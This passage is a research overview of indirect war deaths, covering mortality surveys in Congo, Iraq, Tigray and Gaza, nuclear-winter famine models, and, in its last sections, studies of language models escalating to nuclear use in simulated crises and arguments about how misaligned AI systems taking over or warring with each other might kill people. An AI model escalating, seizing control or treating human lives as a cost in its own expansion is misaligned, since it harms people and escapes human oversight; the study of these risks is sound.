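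The weighted result was 2.2. The team subtracted the average for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.4, and applied the remainder to a population of 59.9 million, the median of ten competing estimates. This gave about 727,000 excess deaths in 16 months, with a plausible range of 522,000 to 1.05 million.

Household surveys miss families that have died out or scattered. In more than a fifth of the households the Congo team approached, nobody over 16 was at home, and interviewers moved on to the next one. Relatives chose the cause of death from a list, and nobody checked it. Deaths also cluster, so the results depend heavily on which places are sampled. The monthly death rate ranged from 0.8 in one Congolese zone to 7.1 in another. Violent deaths cluster even more. In a 2004 survey of Iraq, violence accounted for 15 percent of deaths when a single group of households in the city of Falluja was excluded, and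 51 percent when it was included.

### Congo and the dispute over its baseline

The IRC estimated from all five surveys that 5.4 million more people died between August 1998 and April 2007 than would have died at the regional death rate. Violence caused fewer than a tenth of the deaths. Most people died of malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia, malnutrition and complications around birth, and 2.1 million of the excess deaths came after the war's formal end in 2002. Butty (2010) reported that the estimate made the conflict the most lethal since the Second World War. That article, *A New Study Finds Death Toll in Congo War too High*, covered criticism of the figure by the Human Security Report Project, a research institute in Canada led by Andrew Mack.

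African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010) summarises the institute's two main objections. The institute argued that the first two surveys, which covered only the east, did not use representative samples. Their child death rates were far higher than those in a separate national health survey, which showed child mortality falling slowly over the same years. The institute also argued that an African average was the wrong baseline for Congo, which was near the bottom of the region on almost every measure of development. When it recalculated the last three surveys with a higher baseline, their estimate of excess deaths fell from more than 2.8 million to fewer than 900,000.

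In one thought experiment, Congo's death rate averages 2.0 per 1,000 a month over the next ten years, slightly lower than before. The IRC's method would add another 5.8 million excess deaths, but with a baseline of 2.0 it would add none.

The IRC's defenders replied that its baseline was already high. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) points out that the last census, in 1984, had given a rate of 1.3, and the United Nations children's fund had estimated 1.2 for 1996. The IRC used 1.5 for most of its calculations to avoid exaggerating the toll. The institute's preferred figure of 2.0 was the rate in western Congo in 2000, when the country was at war. Using it as the baseline assumes that the war had not raised mortality there, so it is probably too high. But 1.5 may be too low for such a poor country, and nobody can settle the question because Congo has had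 no census since 1984.

The argument became bitter. In a reply also titled *Human Security Report*, Les Roberts called the institute's report unscholarly and noted that its previous edition had stressed how many more people die of war-related disease than of bombs and bullets. Mack (2010), in *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based*, objected to both the tone and the content of Roberts's criticism. HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports* blamed newspapers for turning an unresolved academic debate into sensational headlines.

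The choice of baseline matters most when the wartime death rate is only slightly above it. In the last survey, raising the baseline from 1.4 to 2.0 cuts the excess death rate from 0.8 to 0.2, which removes three-quarters of the excess deaths. In the eastern war zone in 1999–2001, where the IRC found a death rate of 5.4, raising the baseline from 1.5 to 2.0 removes only about an eighth.

The dispute affects the estimated total more than it affects the finding that indirect deaths far outnumbered direct ones, which holds even with the critics' baseline. In those early surveys, roughly a tenth of deaths in the eastern war zone were violent, which gives about six indirect deaths per direct death with the lower baseline and five with the higher one. In 2006–07, violence caused 0.4 percent of deaths nationally, and the ratio was about 90 with the lower baseline and about 22 with the higher one.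 The wartime figures are less reliable if the early samples were unrepresentative.

The war may not have caused all of the excess deaths. Half of those in the last survey occurred outside the five most dangerous provinces, mostly in areas with little fighting since 2002. Congo's economy and health services had been declining for decades before the war. Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that decline, but subtracting a baseline death rate cannot separate its effects from those of the war.

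### Iraq without electricity, and Iraq after 2003

Iraq in 1991 was richer and more urban than Congo, and its cities depended on electricity. In January and February, a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. By the end of the war, the stations produced only a few percent of their previous output. Without power, water plants could not pump or purify enough water. Sewage plants stopped too, and untreated sewage flowed into rivers that people drank from. Diarrhoea, typhoid and cholera spread while hospitals were short of power and medicine.

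Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed households throughout Iraq in August 1991 and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1992. They found that deaths among children under five had roughly tripled, and estimated more than 46,900 excess child deaths between January and August. The loss of electricity was only one of the causes. Child mortality rose more than fivefold in the north, from which hundreds of thousands of Kurds had fled, but by only about 70 percent in Baghdad. International sanctions had also restricted trade since August 1990, and the survey could not separate their effects from those of the bombing.

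The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that, across all ages, the war directly killed about 3,500 civilians, another 30,000 died when the government crushed the uprisings that followed, and about 111,000 people died from the damage to health. The ratio of 3.3 in the Geneva Declaration's list comes from these numbers and counts the uprising deaths as direct. Treating the uprisings as a separate conflict gives about 32 indirect deaths for each civilian the war killed directly. Counting both the uprising deaths and some 61,000 Iraqi soldiers as direct deaths lowers the ratio to 1.2. Air strikes that kill few civilians directly can therefore still cause many civilian deaths.

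Several teams surveyed Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003 and obtained very different ratios. *The Many Victims of War* describes three of their studies, by Roberts, Burnham, Alkhuzai and their colleagues.

| Survey | Period | Violent deaths | Indirect deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues (2004), without Falluja | March 2003–September 2004 | 14,700 | 83,300 | 5.7 |
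| Burnham and colleagues (2006) | March 2003–July 2006 | 601,000 | 54,000 | 0.09 |
| Alkhuzai and colleagues (2008) | March 2003–June 2006 | 151,000 | 259,000 | 1.7 |

The 2008 survey deserves the most weight because it covered 9,345 households, compared with 990 and 1,849 in the earlier two, and other researchers had questioned the accuracy of the 2006 figures. But the Geneva Declaration did not use the survey's own ratio of 1.7. It combined the survey's 259,000 indirect deaths with 87,185 direct deaths from media and official reports to get a ratio of 3.0, although the count of direct deaths covered 18 months more than the survey. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013) attributed about a third of excess deaths to indirect causes, a ratio of about 0.5. Spagat and van Weezel could not distinguish the indirect deaths in this survey, by Hagopian and colleagues,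 from zero. The surveys suggest a ratio of less than two for Iraq after 2003, except for the smallest, whose ratio depends on how it treats Falluja.

### Tigray and Gaza

War broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020 and lasted two years. The government cut off the region for long periods, which made ordinary fieldwork very difficult. A group at Ghent University modelled deaths from killings, hunger and lack of medical care, and estimated about 518,000 civilian deaths. McGowan and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed Tigrayans living abroad about their families, and estimated about 102,000 excess deaths among adults.

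The two totals cover different groups, since the larger one includes children and the smaller one is not limited to civilians. For both to be right, at least 416,000 children would have to have died in a region of some 6 million people, or roughly one child in seven. The diaspora survey found that child mortality rose during the fighting, but with wide variation by age and period. Families with a relative abroad may also have been better off than their neighbours, so the survey may have missed some of the worst hunger. Still, it is based on reports about real people, whereas the model's count of hunger deaths depends on assumptions about how many people die at each level of food shortage.

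Researchers carried out a household survey in Gaza during the war. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Each respondent first listed everyone who had lived in the home on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then said what had happened to each person. Completing the list first made it harder to add dead cousins or neighbours afterwards. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they sought out people who had fled those areas for shelters and tent camps.

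Of the 9,729 people on the lists, 393 had died violently and 64 from other causes. Scaled up to the whole population, this comes to 75,200 violent deaths, or 3.4 percent of Gaza's people, and 16,300 non-violent deaths. Projections by the US Census Bureau implied that 7,716 people would have died anyway over the same period. That leaves an estimated 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, or about 0.11 for each violent death.

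A 2024 letter in The Lancet had projected that indirect deaths could be four times as numerous as violent ones, the Geneva Declaration's average. With 75,200 violent deaths, that would mean about 300,000 indirect deaths. Spagat and colleagues call their results incompatible with such projections. Their estimate of indirect deaths rests on only 64 recorded non-violent deaths, and its margin of error, from 4,540 to 12,500, leaves out any error in the baseline. But the baseline cannot explain the difference in Gaza, unlike in Congo, where it might. Even if the baseline for those 15 months were zero, the ratio of indirect to violent deaths would be only 0.22.

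Other gaps are more worrying. The survey missed households with no survivors, and conditions may have been worse for those who stayed in the closed areas. In plausible scenarios, higher mortality there would raise the estimates by 7 to 27 percent. About 12,200 people were missing, and the main estimate counts all of them as alive. None of this would bring the ratio close to four. The survey is also compatible with reports of terrible losses among the sick. Some 40 percent of dialysis patients had died or left Gaza, but even if all of them had died, that would be only several hundred deaths.

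The survey ended before the worst hunger. A ceasefire began ten days later and collapsed in March 2025, and in August the international body that classifies food crises declared a famine in Gaza City. Spagat and colleagues think the ratio of indirect to violent deaths has probably risen since January 2025. About 67,000 more people would have had to die of hunger, disease or lack of care for indirect deaths to equal the violent deaths up to that date.

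### Comparing 193 countries

A survey covers one war at a time, and researchers rarely choose which wars to survey at random. Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, instead looked for the effect of war in the annual death rates of 193 countries between 1990 and 2017. They removed battle-related deaths from those rates and fitted an equation of this form:

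death rate = constant + β × conflict in the previous year + other factors + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, such as its climate, so the equation compares each country with itself in years after war and years after peace. The year effect accounts for changes common to the whole world. The other factors include income, education, city living, drought and earthquakes. β is the change in the death rate associated with conflict after adjusting for all of these.

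Wars with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year were associated with an estimated 81.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people (range 14.3 to 148.8). Smaller conflicts had no statistically significant effect. Across all wars in the period, this amounted to 29.4 million civilian deaths. Infectious disease, malnutrition and conditions around birth accounted for 21 million, chronic diseases for 6 million, and injuries such as suicide and murder for 2.4 million. Young children had the largest relative increase in mortality. The overall increase lasted two years after a war began, though the data could not rule out a longer effect.

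The difference between small and large conflicts partly explains the quarrel over Congo. Mack's institute had also argued that national death rates fall during most wars, but it counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year. Most such conflicts are too small to affect a country's death rate, which can keep falling as public health improves. The institute's finding is therefore weak evidence of what happens in a major war.

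*The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* cites the 29.4 million as evidence that indirect deaths are much more common than direct ones, and compares it with about 50,000 recorded deaths a year in conflicts involving a state. Over 28 years, those figures give a ratio of 21 indirect deaths per direct death. The count of direct deaths leaves out massacres of civilians and fighting between non-state groups. Adding the roughly 500,000 recorded deaths in the Rwandan genocide alone lowers the ratio to about 15.

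Another result in the study by Jawad and colleagues gives a much lower ratio. Each additional battle-related death per 100,000 people was associated with 1.8 additional civilian deaths per 100,000 in the following year. The study's total of 29.4 million is so much larger because the method multiplies 81.5 deaths per 100,000 by the population of every country at war, regardless of how much of the country the war affects. In a country of a billion people, a border conflict that killed 1,000 would add 815,000 indirect deaths a year. The study's figures imply about 88,000 indirect deaths for each year that a country was at war, and therefore an average population of more than 100 million. Large countries with limited wars must therefore account for much of the total, which makes it a poor basis for a ratio.

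The published range of 22.1 to 36.6 million also looks too narrow. If β could be between 14.3 and 148.8, the same multiplication gives totals from about 5 million to 54 million. When the researchers used a different list of conflicts, the estimated effect fell to 51.2 and was no longer statistically significant.

The test of this result against individual wars is weak. The result implies about 21,000 indirect deaths in Iraq in 2004, close to the yearly average in the 2006 survey. But that survey found by far the fewest indirect deaths for the length of time it covered. The larger 2008 survey implies nearly 78,000 a year.

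A regression of this kind also cannot show that war caused the extra deaths. State collapse may cause both a war and a health crisis, and adjusting for income and education only partly accounts for that. The death rates come from a statistical model that fills gaps where wars have stopped registration. National averages don't show what happened near the fighting, and refugees who die abroad count towards another country's deaths. The regression estimates an average effect for wars since 1990, which would not apply to a war much larger than any of them.

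### What raises or lowers the ratio

Heavy bombardment lowers the ratio of indirect to direct deaths by increasing the number of direct deaths, so a war with a low ratio can still be severe. By the survey's figures, the war in Gaza killed about 3,000 people per 100,000 a year, more than twice the rate for Congo in the Geneva Declaration's list. Indirect deaths were few compared with violent deaths, but at about 300 per 100,000 a year they were still nearly four times the average that Jawad and colleagues found for wars.

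Poverty before the war raises the ratio of indirect to direct deaths, because people who already lack vaccines, clean water and food reserves die quickly when conditions worsen. Children under five made up 19 percent of the people in the last Congo survey and 47 percent of the deaths. In the east, measles, which a vaccine prevents, caused about a tenth of the deaths at that age. In Kosovo, which had working health services, a register of the war's victims lists only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect. But the war was also short and relief came quickly, so it is hard to isolate the effect of good health care. Yemen is poor, yet one study attributed two-thirds of its excess deaths to combat, a ratio of about 0.5.

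Development does not protect people if the services that keep them healthy can all fail at once. In 1991 Iraqis had better health care than most people in the African wars on the list, and *The Many Victims of War* gives this as one reason for Iraq's relatively low ratio. But a town that relies on electric pumps can lose its water overnight, a risk that a village with a hand-dug well does not face.

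Relief can prevent many indirect deaths without reducing the violence. The monthly death rate in Congo's five most dangerous provinces fell from 5.4 per 1,000 in 1999–2001 to 2.6 in 2006–07, as peacekeepers and aid agencies gained access. In the quieter areas just to the west, which received less help, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.1 between the last two surveys. The fighting in the east had also eased, so aid does not account for the whole decline there.

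The ratio of indirect to violent deaths is higher when a war lasts longer and when researchers count deaths over a longer period. Violent deaths largely stop when the fighting ends, but clinics, farms and water systems may take years to recover. In four rural districts of Sierra Leone, people were still dying at almost four times the regional rate three years after the war. Alda and Mc Evoy (2017), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, describe some of the slower effects. A family that loses its breadwinner may send a child to dangerous work or marry off a daughter early, and she may then die in childbirth. A survey taken in the second year of a war, as in Gaza, cannot include such deaths.

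These conditions tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. The poorest countries on the list also had some of the longest wars and the least health care, and many of their soldiers fought with rifles and machetes rather than aircraft. Kosovo had a short war, decent services and rapid relief. None of the 13 conflicts was a long bombardment of a rich country cut off from outside help, so the average of four and the range of 3 to 15 are not sound guides to that kind of war.

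## Simulations: famine after nuclear war, and war games played by AI models

No recorded war has damaged the whole world's food supply at once, so evidence about such a war has to come from simulations. In the famines of the world wars, some country outside the fighting usually had grain to spare, even if it arrived late or not at all. A large nuclear war might cool most farming regions in the same years and leave almost no country with a surplus.

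### From burning cities to lost harvests

In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University published an estimate of how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They linked a climate model to models of crops and fisheries.

When nuclear weapons set cities on fire, the fires release soot, and some of it rises above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight heats the dark particles, so they rise further, spread around the world and dim the sun for years. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way and stayed up for months. But such fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war in the study puts 5 million tonnes into the upper atmosphere. The team took its soot amounts from earlier research instead of simulating the burning cities, and released the soot into the model's atmosphere during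 one week in May.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's croplands cool by up to 1.5°C on average, and with 150 million tonnes by up to 14.8°C. The worst cold comes within two years, but some cooling lasts for more than ten. In the mildest case, the calories from maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fall by 7 percent over the first five years, which would be a larger drop than any since worldwide records began in 1961. In the most severe case, they fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Catches of wild sea fish shrink less, but they supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories.

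To get from harvests to deaths, the team made assumptions about what people would do. Everyone eats the stored food in the first year, international trade in food stops, and people eat half of the grain that normally goes to livestock. Each country then shares out what it has so as to keep as many people as possible alive on 1,911 calories a day, and the rest get nothing. In simplified form:

calories without trade = normal calories × domestic production ÷ domestic supply

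people fed = population × calories left per person ÷ 1,911

In an invented country, 10 million people each eat 2,400 calories a day and import a quarter of their food. If trade ends, 1,800 calories remain per person, enough to feed 9.4 million people. If the cold then cuts the harvest by 40 percent, 1,080 calories remain per person, and about 4.3 million people starve. If trade continued and all food, including imports, fell by 40 percent, 2.5 million would starve.

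The table shows the team's results. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The ratios come from dividing one column of deaths by the other.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths by the end of year 2 (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 | 255 | 9.4 |
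| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 | 926 | 17.8 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 | 1,426 | 14.7 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 | 2,081 | 16.4 |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 | 2,512 | 15.3 |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 | 5,341 | 14.8 |

These ratios are far above the average of four that researchers took from surveys of recent wars. They are slightly too high even on the team's own assumptions, because the team did not subtract the people the bombs killed from those who needed food. Subtracting all of them from the famine deaths lowers each ratio by exactly one.

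The baseline is a bigger problem in the smallest war, where much of the famine comes from the assumption that trade in food ends. By the team's calculations, ending that trade without any war or cooling would leave enough food for only 94.8 percent of the world's people. The other 5.2 percent of 6.7 billion is about 350 million people, more than the 255 million who starve in the smallest war. The war's figure is lower because people in that scenario eat some of the livestock's grain. If the world shared its food evenly, there would be enough for everyone after that war without any change to farming. There would be enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot if people also ate all the livestock's grain and wasted nothing. Only after the war between the United States and Russia would there be too little food however people shared it.

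### Deaths in countries that took no part

Most of the people who starve in these simulations live outside the countries at war. The largest scenario assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which together had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of the study's population figures. Even if all of those people starved, 3.2 billion of the 5.3 billion famine deaths, or 60 percent, would be in other countries.

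India and Pakistan had about 1.4 billion people. Even if all of them died in the famine after the largest war between the two countries, at least 1.1 billion people would die elsewhere. The model's actual number of deaths elsewhere must be much higher, because India and Pakistan are warm and lose only 16 to 18 percent of their calories, compared with 79 percent in the United States and 89 percent in Russia. If the share of people who starve roughly matches the share of calories lost, about 250 million would starve in India and Pakistan, and nine in ten of the famine's victims would live elsewhere. This estimate understates hunger in the two countries, because the model leaves out wrecked roads, radioactive soil and broken supply chains.

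Persians starved in the First World War partly because foreign armies fought in their country and took its food. In the simulation, famine can reach neutral countries without any soldiers entering them. The belligerents also cannot spare particular countries once the soot is in the upper atmosphere.

### Whether the soot would rise

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, dispute the start of this chain. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons each. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the air 9 to 13 kilometres up, their climate model cooled about as much as earlier ones had. But their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where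 rain soon removed it. The resulting cooling was much smaller and lasted no more than five years.

The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the climate but disagree about the fire. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb. If Los Alamos is right, most of the 255 million famine deaths simulated for the smallest war would not happen, unless governments stopped the food trade anyway, and the ratio could fall from about nine to below one.

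Alan Robock of the Rutgers team and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, covered too short a time, and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into clouds, which would carry smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos group added runs with different amounts of fuel, defended the wind speed, and said that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They agreed that the clouds needed more research. They also accepted that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, in which many fires merge and the heat drives a powerful column of rising air, but argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete.

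The gap concerning clouds is serious, because the whole dispute is over how high the smoke rises. The point about concrete is reasonable, but it applies to 100 small weapons in South Asia. It does not show what thousands of weapons seven times as powerful would do to cities in North America, Europe and China.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that most scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while most at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that depends on being able to strike first. That motive may explain why they took up the subject, but it is not evidence about how a concrete city burns.

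Agreement among the famine studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them use the same climate data, as *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out. Researchers at Penn State University recently simulated maize with a separate crop model, and PreventionWeb reports that annual production fell by 7 percent after a regional war and 80 percent after a global one. This supports the estimates of lost harvests. But the researchers assumed about the same amounts of soot as the Rutgers team, so their result doesn't test the estimates of how much soot the fires would produce.

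### Stored and substitute food

The Rutgers team left out several ways of finding more food. Governments could ration their stores to last beyond the first year. Farmers could switch to hardier crops, build greenhouses or plant land in warmer regions, and factories could make sugar from wood or protein from bacteria that feed on methane. People could also eat mushrooms, seaweed and insects. The team doubted that people could make these changes in time to help in the second year.

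Substitute foods would help most where the shortfall is small. After an India–Pakistan war with 16 million tonnes of soot, the world has about 6 percent fewer calories than normal once people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. After the war between the United States and Russia, it has 77 percent fewer. New foods would then have to replace most of what people eat, with much of the world's industry destroyed. The team also left out some factors that would worsen hunger, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, stronger ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination.

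### What the National Academies concluded

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, requested by the US Congress. The committee ran no simulations of its own and excluded radioactive fallout. It traced the steps from explosions to hunger and listed what scientists don't know about each. It judged that scientists understand the climate physics relatively well and know least about fires and their smoke, and about how leaders, markets and communities would behave. Because errors add up from step to step, the committee concluded that nobody can yet calculate the precise consequences of any given war, and it called for systematic comparisons between models.

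The committee also thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half of the 4,400 in the Rutgers team's largest war, and its scenario for regional powers has 150. The two smallest wars in the table, with 100 and 250 small weapons, are the closest to that regional scenario. Their famine deaths are 255 million and 926 million, well below the 2 billion or more that people often quote for a war between India and Pakistan.

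In 2026 researchers simulated a regional nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia and found that it could disrupt the climate for years and spread fallout far from the explosions, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

### Language models as national leaders

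Famine models assume a fixed number of nuclear explosions and leave out the decision to order them. In other simulations, researchers study that decision by giving a language model, an AI system that produces text, the role of a national leader or adviser in an invented crisis and recording what it chooses. These games measure how readily the language models escalate on behalf of states. They do not model human deaths from a war between AI systems, because the belligerents are countries and the researchers set the aims.

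*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early example, in which several models ran invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive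 one to represent an accident, and told only that player.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme actions it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats usually failed, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

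Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The set-up may also have encouraged aggression, since accidents could only make matters worse, one leader had a reputation for taking risks, and some scenarios told the players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison, but notes that in an earlier US–China game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

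A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with real countries in the leading role. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

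The two results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If a player used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of decisions, independently each time, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half of such games. That is still well short of Payne's 95 percent, so his long contests, with a winner and a loser, probably made the models more aggressive.

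Small changes in the question also altered the answers. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. When asked each escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of the questions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a game about a crisis over Greenland, found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, and that an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. This was a much milder test, because escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure. These results make it risky to predict from one game how a model would act elsewhere, let alone how a system with its own aims would act.

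The games also leave out the harm that the famine models describe. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models had to decide the last round of a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch destroyed the opponent and won the game, with no retaliation, soot or failed harvests. Jensen and colleagues report that some models launched far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. By the Rutgers team's estimates, even a one-sided attack could starve the attacker's own people if it burned enough cities, but the models in this game had no such reason not to launch.

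## What has been argued about human deaths in wars between AI systems

Many of the arguments about wars in which AI systems fight on their own behalf are in blog posts and comments, and formal work has barely begun. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models when an AI system would turn against people. It notes that two systems might fight over resources even if neither had wanted to harm anyone, but leaves such conflicts to future research.

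In a 2023 comment, Paul Christiano described how a war between AI systems would kill people. He was replying to Nate Soares, who had argued that an AI system with no interest in people would destroy them. Christiano thought the argument should start with how much the system would gain by destroying them.

### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano guessed that killing everybody would increase an AI system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of the gain would come from speed. AI systems that expanded their industry as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for humans, and avoiding this would delay them by closer to a month than a year. A month is a billionth of about 83 million years, so the delay would hardly matter to a system that planned to use the resources of space for longer than that. Christiano also considers the energy in plants and animals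 negligible, along with the effort a very powerful system would need to guard against human resistance.

Sparing people takes so few resources that even a very slight preference can decide whether they live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thought that AI systems might well care that much about the civilisation that made them, or spare it because someone else would reward them for doing so. He therefore put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent rather than 99 percent.

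Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take few of an AI system's resources but denies that this protects them. In *The Sun is big* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he imagines AI systems that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce their income by about 0.45 billionths. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks. People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because the systems could probably produce more with it than people could offer in exchange. Yudkowsky is right that the small amount of resources needed protects nobody unless the system has some preference for keeping people alive. Christiano would agree, but the two disagree about how likely a system is to have that preference.

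### Why a war would raise the cost

In a war between two AI systems, the side that finishes building its industry a few days earlier may win and take nearly everything, whereas AI systems working together would gain almost nothing from finishing a few days sooner. Each side may therefore seize what people need or ruin their habitat, because holding back could let its enemy finish first. This is why Christiano ranked such a war first among the reasons humanity might die after a takeover, ahead of an AI system's complete indifference, though he said he had not thought about the subject much.

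To use invented numbers, suppose two AI systems are evenly matched, and keeping people alive would lower one side's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. That side would give up, in expectation, 5 percent of everything at stake, which is 50 million times the billionth it would give up in peacetime. A system that cared about people just enough to make the peacetime sacrifice would not make this one. Even a system that cared a great deal might refuse, because if it lost the war, the winner would decide whether people lived.

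If both sides held back equally, however, neither would fall behind the other, and sparing people would again require little sacrifice. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the two systems being unable to agree to this or to trust each other to keep the agreement.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to weaker AI systems that are still trying to take over. These systems might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill people because they had no other way to be sure of winning. Humanity would then be a belligerent rather than a bystander, and the deaths would be deliberate.

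*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how AI could kill nearly everyone, and two of its scenarios contain parts of Christiano's. In one, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. In the other, states give fleets of drones automatic rules for retaliation, and the drones keep fighting while the people of those states die out. The first scenario involves no war, and the war in the second is between states. Critch and Tsimerman use both scenarios to show that such outcomes are possible, and they don't estimate the probability of either.

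### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Assuming that misaligned AI systems have taken over, he expects about 50 percent of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent. He also counts people as dead if their minds are changed against their will so drastically that they become, in effect, different people.

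| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Another 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| AI systems that actively want to kill or alter people | 4% | Another 4% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Together, the three causes give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

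Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion follows Christiano's reasoning about what sparing people would require. He thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of all resources. He sees an 85 percent chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a chance of about 70 percent that a slight motive exists and is enough. He then makes small allowances for systems that care much more about people and for systems that do not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

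A slight motive to spare people might not be enough if a system is impatient, makes mistakes or never acts on such a minor aim. Greenblatt's other exception is an industrial race between several AI systems that cannot coordinate to slow it. If sparing people would take a substantial part of any one system's resources, a slight motive would not save anyone. This is close to Christiano's argument about war, except that the systems need not be fighting each other.

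Greenblatt gives no separate figure for the race or for war, but his numbers imply an upper limit for the race. If the race were the only reason a slight motive could fail, it would account for 85 percent of 20 percent, or 17 percent, of takeovers. The true share must be lower because there are other reasons. This limit does not apply to war, because fighting between AI systems could also cause some of the deaths he attributes to the takeover itself. He notes that with more rogue systems, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death, for instance in a pandemic. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so his numbers are best read as a way of laying out the argument.

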